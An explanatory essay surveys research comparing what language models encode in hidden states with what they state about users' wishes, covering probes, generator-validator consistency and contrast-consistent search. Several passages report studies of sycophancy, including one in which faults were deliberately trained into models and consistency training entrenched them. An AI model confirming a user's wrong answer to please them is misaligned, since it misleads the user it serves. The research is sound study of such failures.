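# What language models encode and what they state about users' wishes

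## What it means to encode a user's wish without stating it

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers first train it to predict the next piece of a passage and then to answer requests. Users judge the answers by whether they got what they wanted, which their requests rarely state in full. Something in the model's computation has to connect the words of a request to its purpose, and researchers can look for that connection in the text the model writes or in the numbers it computes beforehand. These two sources often give conflicting evidence about the same request. A growing body of research compares them and raises the question of whether the numbers reflect the user's intent more consistently than the text does.

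### Three readings of one request

A traveller in an airport asks an assistant for a faster way to a distant terminal. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) uses a request like this to show how many ways one purpose can be worded. The traveller might complain about the distance and ask for shortcuts, or just ask the way to the gate of a particular flight. Suppose the traveller could want either the quickest route or the one with the least walking.

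An observer can try to infer from the reply which of these the model has picked up. If it recommends a fast shuttle with a long walk at the end, it has treated the request as a matter of speed. The observer can also ask the model in a separate prompt what the traveller wants, and take the answer as its *stated judgment*. Or the observer can ignore the output and examine the model's *hidden states*, the vectors of numbers it computes for each piece of text. This is done with a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts the purpose from those numbers.

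A model's reply, its stated judgment and a probe's output are all indirect evidence of the user's intent. Somebody has to classify the reply, the stated judgment depends on how the observer phrases the question, and the probe's accuracy is limited by the quality of the labelled examples used to train it.

### From hidden state to probability

A model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a few dozen layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from earlier positions, but never later ones, to the vector at each position. A further calculation then processes each vector separately. The vector at a position after a given layer is called the hidden state, written h. From the hidden state at the last position after the last layer, the model computes a probability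 for every token that could come next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the input and repeats the process.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that anything that affects the next token has to reach the final vector. A fact about the request can therefore be encoded in a hidden state halfway through the network and never affect the answer.

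A linear probe is about the simplest reader one could attach to a hidden state. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of those numbers times their weights, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ converts the total to a value between 0 and 1. If h had only two numbers, (2, −1), with w = (0.8, 0.5) and b = −0.1, the total would be 1.0 and p about 0.73. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until p is near 1 for requests labelled "quickest route" and near 0 for requests labelled "least walking".

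Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, fitted such a probe and compared its answer with the model's own Yes or No, taking both from the same run on the same prompt. Their questions are about cause and effect, not users' wishes. The most informative items describe a world that contradicts common sense, such as one where smoking prevents lung cancer. On 80 such items, the probe recovered the answer that the prompt supports at least 96.9 percent of the time in each of eight models, while the models' own answers were right between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time.

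In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) study something closer to what users want. They asked whether a request needs outside information, whether it needs some calculation, and whether it changes an external system, as a booking does. Their probes on Llama 3.1 8B got all three labels right for 94.02 percent of 920 test requests. The same model got all three right for 68.04 percent when they gave it the definitions and four worked examples and asked it for the labels.

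I would not read all of those 26 points as hidden knowledge.

The probes learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the model had only four to draw on when it answered, so part of the gap may come from the probes learning the researchers' labelling conventions. The labels also follow the literal verb in a request rather than everything the user wants, so "find a hotel" counts as changing nothing even when the user means to book one.

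### Stability, and how unstable outputs are

Both comparisons measure accuracy, meaning agreement with a label. Stability is a separate property. Kunievsky and Evans define it for a model's responses by requiring that the model produce the same distribution of responses to two prompts with the same intent, and different distributions when the intents differ. Because exact equality is too strict, they let an evaluator decide which responses count as the same (such as "three" and "3") and allow a tolerance. The same two conditions apply to a stated judgment or a probe.

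To measure how far models fall short, the researchers wrote 24 estimation questions in each of five domains, such as health and personal finance. One question is how many kilocalories an adult burns in an hour of a given activity. They used twelve different activities and counted each as a different intent. GPT-4.1 then translated every question through two other languages and back into English, and the researchers kept ten versions that differed as much as possible while passing an automatic check for equal meaning. Two human annotators reviewed 200 pairs. One judged that 95 percent of the rewordings kept the intent, and the other judged that 91 percent did. Five Llama and Gemma models answered each version 25 times, producing about 1.77 million usable responses.

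Averaged over the models, changes of intent accounted for 38.5% of the variance in the numerical answers and changes of wording for 15.7%. The remaining 45.8% was variation among answers to the same prompt. Intent accounted for only about 20% of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones, but the larger models were also more sensitive to wording.

Some cases are worse than the averages suggest. When asked how many hours a month a city's social planning department spends coordinating events, Gemma 27B answered around 40 for some wordings, 60 to 80 for others, and mostly above 100 for the rest. Wording accounted for 69 percent of the variance in these answers, and intent for 16 percent.

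The exact shares are uncertain, since the wording share was about 0.27 when the researchers refitted the data under other statistical assumptions. "Intent" here means little more than which quantity the user is asking about. Still, on either estimate, wording has a considerable effect on the answers, and it should have none.

The large residual share affects any comparison with a probe. These models sampled their answers from their output probabilities, so one prompt can yield different numbers, whereas a probe returns the same p for the same prompt. Comparing sampled replies with a probe would count that randomness as instability of the output. It is fairer to compare the probe with the model's answer probabilities, as Ding and Zhang do.

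### A toy case

The traveller's request comes in four wordings. The model's output treats the third as a request for the route with the least walking and the other three as requests for the quickest route, so only three of the six possible pairs of wordings agree. A probe on the same four prompts returns the quickest route each time, so all six pairs agree.

| Reading | Four wordings | Agreeing pairs | Correct if the user wants A | Correct if the user wants B |
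|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | A, A, B, A | 3 of 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Probe | A, A, A, A | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

The probe is more stable whatever the user wants, but if the user wants B, it is wrong every time. Kunievsky and Evans make the same point with a model that has seen only economic data from 2020. When asked about 2023, it may give the same outdated answer however the question is worded.

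A second traveller has a bad knee and wants B, and this request also comes in four wordings. A probe that returns A for all eight wordings still agrees perfectly within each request. But its output should differ in all 16 pairs that match a wording of one request with a wording of the other, and it differs in none. Because its output is constant, the probe carries no information about either traveller's intent.

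Counting labels can also make a probe look more consistent than it is. Suppose its values of p for the first traveller were 0.95, 0.90, 0.52 and 0.93. All four round to A, but the third wording, which flipped the output, also moved the probe almost to the boundary.

### Controls for a probe

A probe can score well for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as being flexible enough to memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by training probes on random labels for each word. On the real task, naming parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2 percent and a more flexible one 97.3 percent. On the random labels, the linear probe scored 71.2 percent and the flexible one 92.8 percent, so the flexible probe's success on the real task is much weaker evidence about the hidden states. The difference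 between real and control accuracy is called the probe's selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the way to put probe accuracy in context. Many studies use a simpler test and shuffle the labels among the examples. When Ding and Zhang did this, accuracy fell by 0.30 to 0.36.

Shuffled labels do not rule out that the probe only detects vocabulary. A bag-of-words baseline can test this, because it is a classifier that uses only the words and short phrases in the request and nothing from the model. In the study by Choo and colleagues, this baseline reached 83.26 percent accuracy, so word counts alone could account for most of the Llama probe's accuracy. The researchers then wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. One mentions a report titled "Current Stock", which suggests a need for live data, although the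 request itself supplies the figure. On these requests, the baseline fell to 38.64 percent and the probe to 60.45 percent. The probe evidently detects more than vocabulary, but it lost a third of its accuracy when the vocabulary was misleading. The researchers report the models' stated labels only for the ordinary test set, so this experiment does not show whether the accuracy of those labels would have fallen further than the probe's.

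The last control is a grouped split, which keeps related examples together in either the training set or the test set. If one wording of a request is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can succeed by recognising the request. Choo and colleagues kept all eight requests from each scenario together, and Ding and Zhang kept each question with its reversed version. A test of rewording has to keep all versions of a request in one group.

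### Decodable, causal, used

If a probe passes all these controls, the label is *decodable*, meaning that an outsider can predict it from the hidden state. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate this from two further claims. Information is *causal* if changing the hidden state changes the output, and *used* if the model relied on it for its own decision. They studied model judges, which are language models that choose the better of two replies, and they claim that the information in their judges is decodable and causal, but not that it is used.

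Information that a probe can decode from a model may not affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true, and broke the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B into thousands of simpler features. They ranked the features by how closely they match the probe's weights, then separately by how strongly the model's True or False answer responds to them. The top 100 features on each list had only 12 in common. Removing features that appear on both lists flipped up to 27 percent of the model's answers, compared with 6 percent for features that only the probe relies on and 1 percent for random ones. When the features were ranked on one half of the data and tested on the other, the contrast shrank to 12 against 8.5 percent, so the order of the effects seems reliable, but the size of the difference less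 so.

The opposite mismatch also occurs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, replacing some hidden states in the middle layers changed the count, although probes could recover little from those states.

Ding and Zhang tested their probe direction by intervening on it. Deleting it removed 96 percent of the difference between the model's outputs for a question and for its reversed version, so the direction takes part in the computation. But pushing the hidden state along that direction, a form of *steering*, hardly changed the answers, so the direction does not control the answer by itself. Copying in the whole hidden state from a matching commonsense question corrected 57 percent of 42 wrong answers.

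Even a clean intervention doesn't settle whether the model uses the encoded wish. The intervention may force the model into a state it never reaches on ordinary requests, and the model may behave differently there than when a traveller types a question.

### When an internal signal counts as a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria, each a matter of degree, that a signal inside a model should meet before it is called a belief. The criteria are meant for beliefs about facts, but they also apply to beliefs about what a user wants.

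*Accuracy* requires the signal to be right on cases where the model can be expected to be right. Researchers can pick settled cases when they test for facts, but this is harder for wishes because the label usually comes from an annotator rather than the user.

*Coherence* requires the signal to be logically consistent and to stay the same when the wording changes. If it marks "the user wants speed" as true, it should mark "the user does not want speed" as false. Coherence therefore includes the part of stability that concerns wording. Earlier probes failed this criterion badly. One probe for truth scored above 80 percent on common facts but fell to between 40 and 60 percent once the dataset included sentences with "not", even after some training on other negated sentences.

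*Uniformity* requires the same readout to work across subjects, so that a probe fitted on travel requests also works on requests about code. *Use* requires the model to draw on the signal as it would a belief when it produces its output.

Neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own to show that a probe tracks truth. Many properties coincide with truth on any practical dataset, such as being true and easy to look up online, and a probe can be accurate by tracking one of those. It can also be coherent, because these properties are logically consistent too. A method that trains on contrast pairs, two inputs identical except that they assert opposite answers, relies on coherence and proved fragile for that reason. The analogue for wishes would be a probe that tracks what most users want. It would be accurate on typical requests and its output would not change when a request was reworded,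 but it would be wrong about any user who wants something unusual.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether a belief must also persist as a conversation goes on. For a user's intent, the question is hard to avoid, because people add context as they go, often without changing what they want.

### Two hypotheses

There are two possible explanations for why probes score better than the model's stated judgments at identifying what a user wants. The model may form a stable concept of the user's intent that a faulty output stage then distorts. Or the internal signal may be as fragile as the output, and probes score better because they were trained with labels and tested on favourable examples.

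*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a model's output stage can be faulty. In six base models (models before their training as assistants), probes could tell true from false negated statements almost perfectly, such as the statement that an Indian city is not in China. Several of the models still answered such questions poorly, and later training repaired their answers. Laubrock also trained a model on about 2,000 correct judgments of whether a news text came from a human or an AI. Its answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but on chat messages they were reversed, matching those of a probe also trained on news. This suggests that a direction that is right for one kind of text can be wrong for another, both inside the model and in its answers.

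Rewording can distinguish the two hypotheses. If the concept is steady, p should stay well on the same side of 0.5 when a new wording flips the stated judgment, and it should cross 0.5 when the intent changes but the wording barely does. If the signal is fragile, p should drift on the same wordings that flip the stated judgment, and the probe's performance should fall towards the bag-of-words baseline on unfamiliar wordings.

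Training a probe on ten wordings of each request, all with the same label, can easily spoil the test, because the probe can learn to ignore whatever in the hidden state varies with wording. Its stability across wordings would then come from its training rather than from the model. It is safer to train the probe on one style of wording, test it on new requests in other styles, and record the model's answer probabilities for the same prompts.

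Comparing a model's outputs with each other cannot establish whether it encodes a wish it doesn't state. For example, a model sometimes gives an answer and then rejects it when asked to check it, which is called the generator-validator gap. This gap is equally consistent with the model having a stable concept that one kind of prompt elicits poorly and with it having no settled judgment at all.

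## Models that reject their own answers

In September 2023, ChatGPT was asked "what is 7+8" and answered 15. When given the prompt "7+8=15, True or False", it answered "False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure how often models contradict themselves like this.

### Pairing an answer with a check

These tests prompt the same model twice. A generator prompt asks it for an answer, and a validator prompt shows it that answer and asks whether it is right. Counting approvals would give a perfect score to a model that approves everything, so Li and colleagues randomized the tests. For arithmetic, they randomly asked for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one, and the validator had to accept the correct answers and reject the deliberate errors. For changes of writing style, they showed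 the original text and the model's rewrite in random order, and the validator had to pick the rewrite. With these changes, a model that approves everything scores about 50 percent.

The June 2023 version of GPT-4 (0613) was consistent 76 percent of the time on average, and Alpaca-30B, an open model, 60 percent. GPT-4 was consistent 95 percent of the time on trivia questions but only 52 percent, close to chance, on a task where two instructions conflict and the model should follow the one with priority. Both models were superseded long ago, and their scores don't show how consistent current models are.

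Li and colleagues then tried to close the gap with consistency fine-tuning, which uses no human labels. They collected pairs of answers and checks, discarded every pair in which the two disagreed, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process with the improved model. Alpaca-30B's consistency rose from 60 to 93 percent after two rounds. Part of that rise came from letting the model write out its working on the two arithmetic tasks, which raised the average to about 65 percent before any fine-tuning. Training on all the pairs, without the filtering, left consistency at 63 percent.

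### Agreement across all candidate answers

This test covers only answers that the model produces when asked, so a model can pass it and still treat other answers inconsistently. The small model Gemma-2-2B, for example, gives "fruit" as the most likely continuation of "Olives are a kind of", but answers "No" when asked whether olives are fruit. It also makes the opposite error, agreeing that poodles are mammals but assigning "mammal" a fairly low probability after "A poodle is a kind of".

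Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, therefore compared the two roles over a whole set of candidate answers, including ones the model would rarely produce. Each candidate gets two scores:

generator score = log( p / (1 − p) )

validator score = log( P(yes) / P(no) )

Here p is the probability of the answer's first token after the generator prompt, and P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities of the two replies to the validator prompt. The measure of consistency is the correlation between the two scores, multiplied by 100. It is 100 if one score rises exactly linearly with the other across all candidates and 0 if the scores have no linear relation.

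Gemma-2-2B scored 76 on a task about which category a thing belongs to, but 55 among the correct answers alone. Much of the 76 came from both roles separating right answers from wrong ones, and they agreed less about which right answers were better.

RankAlign, the training method that gives the paper its title, changes the validator's ranking to match the generator's. It takes two question-answer pairs whose generator probabilities clearly differ. If u₁ is the log-probability of "Yes" for the pair the generator favours, and u₂ is the same quantity for the other pair, the loss in its simplest form is

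loss = −log σ(u₁ − u₂).

Suppose u₁ is −1.2 and u₂ is −0.3, so the validator ranks them in the wrong order. The difference u₁ − u₂ is −0.9 and the loss is 1.24. If training swaps the two values, the loss falls to 0.34.

This training raised the correlation by 31.8 points on average across models and tasks. On the category task, Gemma-2-2B's correlation rose from 76 to 94. The trained model still had a higher correlation than the original when the researchers reworded both prompts, but its correlation ranged from 77 to 92 across three new versions. Much of the agreement therefore depended on the wording used in training.

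On trivia questions, the same model became more consistent but less accurate as both generator and validator. The correlation among correct answers rose from 19 to 57, but the generator's score for ranking the right answer highly fell from 52.8 to 9.6. (That score is 100 if the right answer always comes first and 50 if it always comes second.) The validator accepted 40 percent of correct answers, down from 64. Two Llama models showed little loss in the generator on the same task.

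### Valid answers that are rarely said

RankAlign treats a low generator probability as a sign of doubt, but an answer can be improbable simply because people rarely use those words. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" are both correct names for a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart. A good validator should accept both, even though a good generator will produce "heart attack" far more often.

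Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, worked out how the two scores should relate in an idealised agent. When asked for a right answer, this agent gives only answers it believes valid, and when asked for a wrong one, only answers it believes invalid. Let p_V be its probability that an answer is valid, p_G the probability that it gives this answer when asked for a right one, and p_W the probability that it gives it when asked for a wrong one. Then

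p_G = p_V · a and p_W = (1 − p_V) · b,

where a is the average chance of choosing this answer when the agent believes it valid, and b is the chance of choosing it as a wrong answer when the agent believes it invalid. Dividing one equation by the other and taking logarithms gives

log( p_V / (1 − p_V) ) = log p_G − log p_W + log(b/a).

The left side is the validator score. If an answer is rare only because its words are rare, a and b are both small and their ratio should be close to 1. The last term then disappears, and the validator score should equal the generator's log-probability minus a baseline. This assumption is hard to check because a and b are averages over unobservable beliefs, which language models may not even have in a consistent form.

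The researchers tried two baselines. The first, used in the formula, is the answer's log-probability when the prompt asks for an incorrect answer. The second, a substitute that takes less compute, is the answer's log-probability with no question before it.

Suppose a user wants a gift for a mother who gardens. The candidates are flowers, gloves and a dibber (a pointed tool for making planting holes). The numbers below are invented and use the baseline that takes less compute.

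| Gift | Generator log-probability | Baseline log-probability | Corrected score | Validator score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | −1 | −2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gloves | −3 | −5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dibber | −7 | −11 | 4 | 2 |

The raw generator scores rank flowers first, and the validator's scores rank the dibber first. The two orders are exactly opposite, so the correlation is −100. But "dibber" is a very rare word, and the request makes it much more likely. Subtracting the baseline gives scores of 1, 2 and 4, which match the validator's order, so the correlation becomes 100. The corrected scores are still twice the validator's, so the idealised equation does not hold exactly. The training method compares only the order, however.

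In real models, the correction alone removed part of the gap. One test used instructions with checkable conditions, such as writing an email with at least ten placeholders. Gemma-2-9B's raw scores ranked a correct response above an incorrect one 57.5 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Without any training, subtracting the baseline that takes less compute raised this to 81 percent and increased the correlation with the validator from 16 to 44. For Python code written to a specification, the same subtraction improved the ranking but lowered the correlation from 34 to 22, although the paper's text describes an improvement on every task. The baseline from the formula raised the correlation to 38.5.

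The accompanying training method, FLORA, moves the generator towards the validator, the opposite direction to RankAlign. It applies the same kind of pairwise loss to the corrected scores and adds ordinary training on labelled examples. On the coding task with Gemma-4-31B, its better version reached a correlation of 76, against 49 for the best earlier method, and the validator's accuracy rose from 71 to 88 percent.

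But with a smaller Qwen model on the same task, plain training on the labels distinguished correct from incorrect code better than FLORA. The experiments also involved ranking fixed sets of answers, so they do not show that the model's first choice improves, which is what a user would notice.

The theory also fits wishes less well than facts. It assumes that every answer is either valid or invalid, but one gift can be somewhat better than another. Even if the corrected scores and the validator rank the gifts in the same order, that order may be wrong for this user. If the mother already owns a dibber and has worn through her gloves, both are wrong to rank a dibber above new gloves.

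### Replies and verdicts about a user's preferences

Few experiments compare a model's replies with its own judgments about what a user wants. Jang, Jun and Lee (2026) come closest in *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure*, which studies assistants that keep a list of a user's preferences. Some preferences don't belong in every reply. For example, a user who likes jokes in casual chat probably doesn't want them in a letter to the tax office.

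The researchers first asked models only to label each stored preference as one to apply or suppress, then asked the same models to write the reply. On one benchmark, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99 percent of the preferences it should suppress, but its replies included them anyway. GPT-5.4 scored the average leakage at 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The two figures use different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

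The labels often got worse when the researchers asked for them and the reply in one response, so a model that seems to know what the user wants may not simply be failing to act on it. Ministral-3-8B correctly suppressed 84 percent of the inappropriate preferences when it only had to label them, but 19 percent when it also had to write the reply. In eleven of twelve combinations of model and dataset, the model followed a wrong label in more cases than it ignored a correct one.

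To isolate the cause, Jang and colleagues used the model's output probabilities to score how far it favoured applying a preference over suppressing it, as log P(apply) − log P(suppress). They compared three prompts that differed only in whether the labels were to be followed by nothing, a fixed phrase or a personalised answer. Telling the model that a personalised answer would follow shifted the scores towards "apply" before it had written any of that answer. The scores still separated preferences that belonged in the reply from those that didn't about as well as before. Subtracting one constant from the scores, estimated on separate data, reduced the leakage and kept most of the preferences that belonged.

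The order of the scores stayed fairly steady while the threshold for outputting "apply" moved. This is better evidence of a persistent judgment than a contradiction between two answers alone, but it comes from output probabilities and can be explained without a hidden concept of the user's wishes.

The researchers also trained probes on hidden states from the labelling prompts and tested them on hidden states from the reply prompts. For Ministral-3-14B, the probes ranked a preference to apply above one to suppress 80 to 100 percent of the time in the middle and later layers, so the information was evidently still decodable when the model had to write a reply. But if the request for a reply shifted every probe score towards "apply" by the same amount, the ranking would not change. The result therefore does not show that the internal signal is free of the bias found in the labels.

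A model's replies and verdicts also diverge on which of two replies is better. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, studied a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that trains on its own judgments. They obtained one preference by asking the model to score each reply, and the other by measuring how much more probable each reply had become since an earlier reference version of the model. Comparing the two versions keeps a reply from losing merely because its words are rare. The two preferences still conflicted on about half the pairs, the rate expected if they were unrelated.

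The values a model expresses can also vary with the number of arguments it writes. In the 2025 study *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, the values in answers with ten and twenty arguments matched each other more closely than either matched the values in answers with five. If a model's replies express different values, a single verdict cannot agree with all of them.

Except for the probes, these tests compare one output with another, so they show that a model's answers are unstable but not that a steadier judgment lies behind them. Some of the disagreement may come from switching between free text and a fixed set of answers, since changing the format can by itself change a model's scores.

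### Which side deserves trust

Recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, which is one reason to trust a model's check of its own answer. *UQ* (2025), which built a test from unsolved questions, offers some support. It found that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to answer them. However, the models were checking other models' answers rather than their own, and the strongest model at answering was not always the strongest at checking.

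Models can also apply rules too literally when they check answers. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) had models judge replies against the rules that developers publish for their models' behaviour. When the judge, the replies and the rules all came from the same developer, about 82 percent of replies passed for Anthropic, 76 percent for OpenAI and 64 percent for Google. One OpenAI rule tells the model to give generic advice with a disclaimer in emergencies, and the judges marked down several models for explaining how to perform CPR. That verdict was wrong, because a user helping someone whose heart has stopped wants those instructions.

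The two training methods adjust different sides. RankAlign reports that moving the validator towards the generator closed the gap better than the reverse, and suggests that generator probabilities may be better calibrated, meaning that they better match how often answers are right. For FLORA, an overlapping group of researchers chose tasks on which the validator was stronger, and moved the generator instead. Which side to trust therefore depends on the task, and finding out requires labelled cases.

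For wishes, those labels should come from the user where possible. Jang and colleagues had grounds to prefer the verdict over the reply because their benchmarks included labels. Without them, the 99 percent would only be the share of cases in which the model's verdict was "suppress". Their results also suggest that a verdict the model gives in isolation may be accurate and still poorly predict the verdict it gives when it also has to answer.

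### Whether agreement repairs the judgment

Training for agreement can improve accuracy if errors are less likely than correct answers to pass the check. Li and colleagues found this in arithmetic, where filtering out the answers that disagreed with their checks raised the share of correct answers from 66 to 83 percent for Alpaca-30B. But a weak model can easily approve its own mistakes. For the smaller Alpaca-7B, filtering raised the share only from 39 to 43 percent, and training then left the generator slightly less accurate than before.

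Agreement and accuracy diverged on one of the harder tasks, in which the model had to change exactly one number in a sum so that the result matched a target.

| Rounds of training | Agreement (%) | Generator accuracy (%) | Validator accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2 | 44.1 | 97.0 |
| 1 | 82.4 | 63.1 | 96.5 |
| 2 | 96.9 | 62.5 | 95.2 |
| 3 | 97.0 | 47.5 | 96.3 |

The first round of training made the generator considerably more accurate. By the third, agreement was at its highest, but most of the gain in accuracy had gone. The check may be partly responsible, because the validator prompt tests only whether the sum is correct. An answer that breaks the user's condition by changing two numbers can still pass. Training on this check can therefore make a model very consistent about the sum without making it follow the condition.

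Zhou and colleagues had more success with preferences. They trained the model's two conflicting preferences towards each other, pushed both away from an undecided 50 percent, and trained on a pair of replies only when the two preferences agreed. The model became better at judging replies, and its win rate on a standard test of helpfulness rose by 14 percent. GPT-4 chose the winners in that test, so the gain shows closer agreement with GPT-4's preferences and is only indirect evidence of closer agreement with what users want.

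Comparisons between models are less encouraging. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten leading models from 2024 and 2025 to produce something with a given property and then judge whether it had that property. The models whose judgments agreed more with what they had produced also repeated more medical mistakes from a physician-confirmed set, even after the researchers controlled for scores on medical exam questions.

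This correlation holds across ten models, but within a single model, agreement about a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Leniency could explain part of the correlation, since much of it depended on one test in which a model produces an answer with incomplete reasoning and may then endorse it. A model with a low standard for completeness would look consistent on that test and might also leave safety warnings out of medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes.

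Africa and Mani (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained known faults into models, then tested seven methods of consistency training on them. One fault was sycophancy, defined as confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Consistency training reduced it in only 25 percent of 174 runs and usually made it worse. In the method closest to a generator-validator check, the model scores its own replies and is then trained on them with the scores attached. This method increased sycophancy by 6 percentage points on average. But consistency training reduced a different fault, broad misbehaviour caused by training on narrow bad advice, in 72 percent of runs.

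Africa and Mani suggest that the outcome depends on how stable the fault is. Agreeing with the user is a simple behavior that varies little between samples, so training for consistency reinforces it, while erratic faults tend to fade. The faults in their models were artificial, and sycophancy increased mainly in base models. In Llama models already trained as assistants, the average change was close to zero.

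*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) reports the opposite result for ordinary Gemma and Gemini models. Two of the same methods made them less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion, without lowering their scores on a general knowledge test. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. Both methods teach a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it does to the same prompt without the cue. An ordinary model's response without the cue is usually sound, but Africa and Mani's was often already sycophantic, so on their account the training extends the model's existing judgment, right or wrong, to prompts with the cue.

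Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should nevertheless train for consistency far more widely, because many faults can't be seen in any single answer. They concede that a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving evasive answers, and recommend combining consistency with a reward for being helpful and specific. To prevent sycophancy, they would require equivalent answers to prompts that differ only in the preference the user reveals. That works for arithmetic, because the user's opinion doesn't change the sum. It would be a mistake when users ask for a gardening gift, because if one user mentions that her mother dislikes cut flowers and another does not, they should get different suggestions.

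## Finding judgments through pairs of opposite statements

Consistency training requires a model's outputs to agree with one another. Researchers can apply a similar requirement to its hidden states to look for a judgment without labels, which would be valuable for users' wishes because the search would not depend on annotators. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced the best-known method of this kind, contrast-consistent search, in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to recover what a model represents as true even when its output is false. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, and they reasoned that few features other than truth would follow that rule inside a model.

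### Contrast-consistent search

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a contrast pair, two copies that differ only in ending with "Yes" or "No". Burns and colleagues used questions about facts, sentiment and topics, but a question about a wish can take the same form. For example, one copy could be the airport traveller's request followed by "Does this traveller want the quickest route? Yes", and the other would end in "No". The model reads both copies, and the researchers take the hidden state at the last token of each, h⁺ for "Yes" and h⁻ for "No".

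Much of the difference between h⁺ and h⁻ comes from the two final words and is unrelated to the right answer. The researchers remove this part by subtracting the average h⁺ over all the questions from each h⁺, and doing the same for h⁻. Suppose that, along some direction, h⁺ exceeds h⁻ by 6 when the right answer is yes and by 4 when it is no. If the dataset has equal numbers of both, the average difference is 5, so this normalisation leaves a difference of +1 for yes and −1 for no.

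A linear probe converts the normalised hidden states into two probabilities: p⁺, that the "Yes" copy is right, and p⁻, that the "No" copy is right. With no labels to learn from, training adjusts the probe to minimise

loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²,

averaged over all the pairs. The squared bracket is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The other term is the confidence loss, which is zero when at least one of them is 0.

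If p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, so the total is 0.10. A probe that always returned 0.5 would be perfectly consistent but useless. Its confidence loss would be 0.25, so training would move it away from that value. A probe could bring the confidence loss to 0 by returning 0 for both copies, but its consistency loss would then be 1.

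To get an answer, the researchers average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. Here that gives 0.75, which they read as yes.

Swapping the two probabilities, so that p⁺ = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.8, also gives a loss of 0.10, but the answer becomes 0.25, or no. The loss cannot determine which end of the direction means "right", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the labels and reported the better one, although they also outline a way to choose without labels. Relying on labels is a small concession for factual questions. With wishes, the wrong choice would make the probe pick out what the traveller wants to avoid.

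### Accuracy and prompt sensitivity

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten. For the other five, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2 percent of the time. Prompting reached 62.8 percent, or 67.2 percent after an adjustment that made the model give both answers equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent, so contrast-consistent search closed about a quarter of the gap between adjusted prompting and the probe. Its gain over adjusted prompting varied from almost 13 points for T5 to a loss of 2 points for RoBERTa.

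The probe's accuracy varied less with the wording of the prompt than the accuracy of the model's output did. The researchers used about nine prompt templates for each dataset, and the standard deviation in accuracy across templates was 3.2 points for the probe, 6.1 for adjusted prompting and 6.9 for plain prompting. They therefore claim to have cut prompt sensitivity in half. This is the earliest direct evidence that an internal signal might be steadier than the output.

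The probe's steady accuracy across wordings is weaker evidence than it looks, because its verdicts could still change. A probe that is right on 70 percent of questions under each of two wordings could make its mistakes on different questions each time, so that its verdicts differ on 60 percent of them. The probe was also trained on all the templates, and the data for each template was first normalised separately, which removes any constant shift that the wording causes. In another experiment, the researchers trained the probe on a single template and tested it on all of them, which is a fairer test. It often still did well, but they report only its average accuracy and not how much that accuracy varied.

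They also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. Most models were unaffected. In UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the output fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent. The accuracy of a probe on the decoder, the part that produces the answer, fell from 81.0 to 73.5 percent, while that of a probe on the encoder, the part that processes the input, rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. In this model, the prefix therefore affected the signal near the output about as much as the output itself, but did not weaken the earlier signal. The researchers add that correctly answered questions had a similar effect, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy because it was unfamiliar rather than because it was false.

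### From yes or no to rankings

Wishes often come in degrees, and a yes-or-no probe cannot show that one gift suits a user somewhat better than another. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) therefore extends the method to rankings. The direct extension is to compare every pair of items, but this takes many runs of the model and can give circular answers, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

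Their other versions show the model one item at a time, as in "The size of Canada is" followed by a blank. The probe turns the hidden state at the blank into a score, s. For items A and B, one of their losses is

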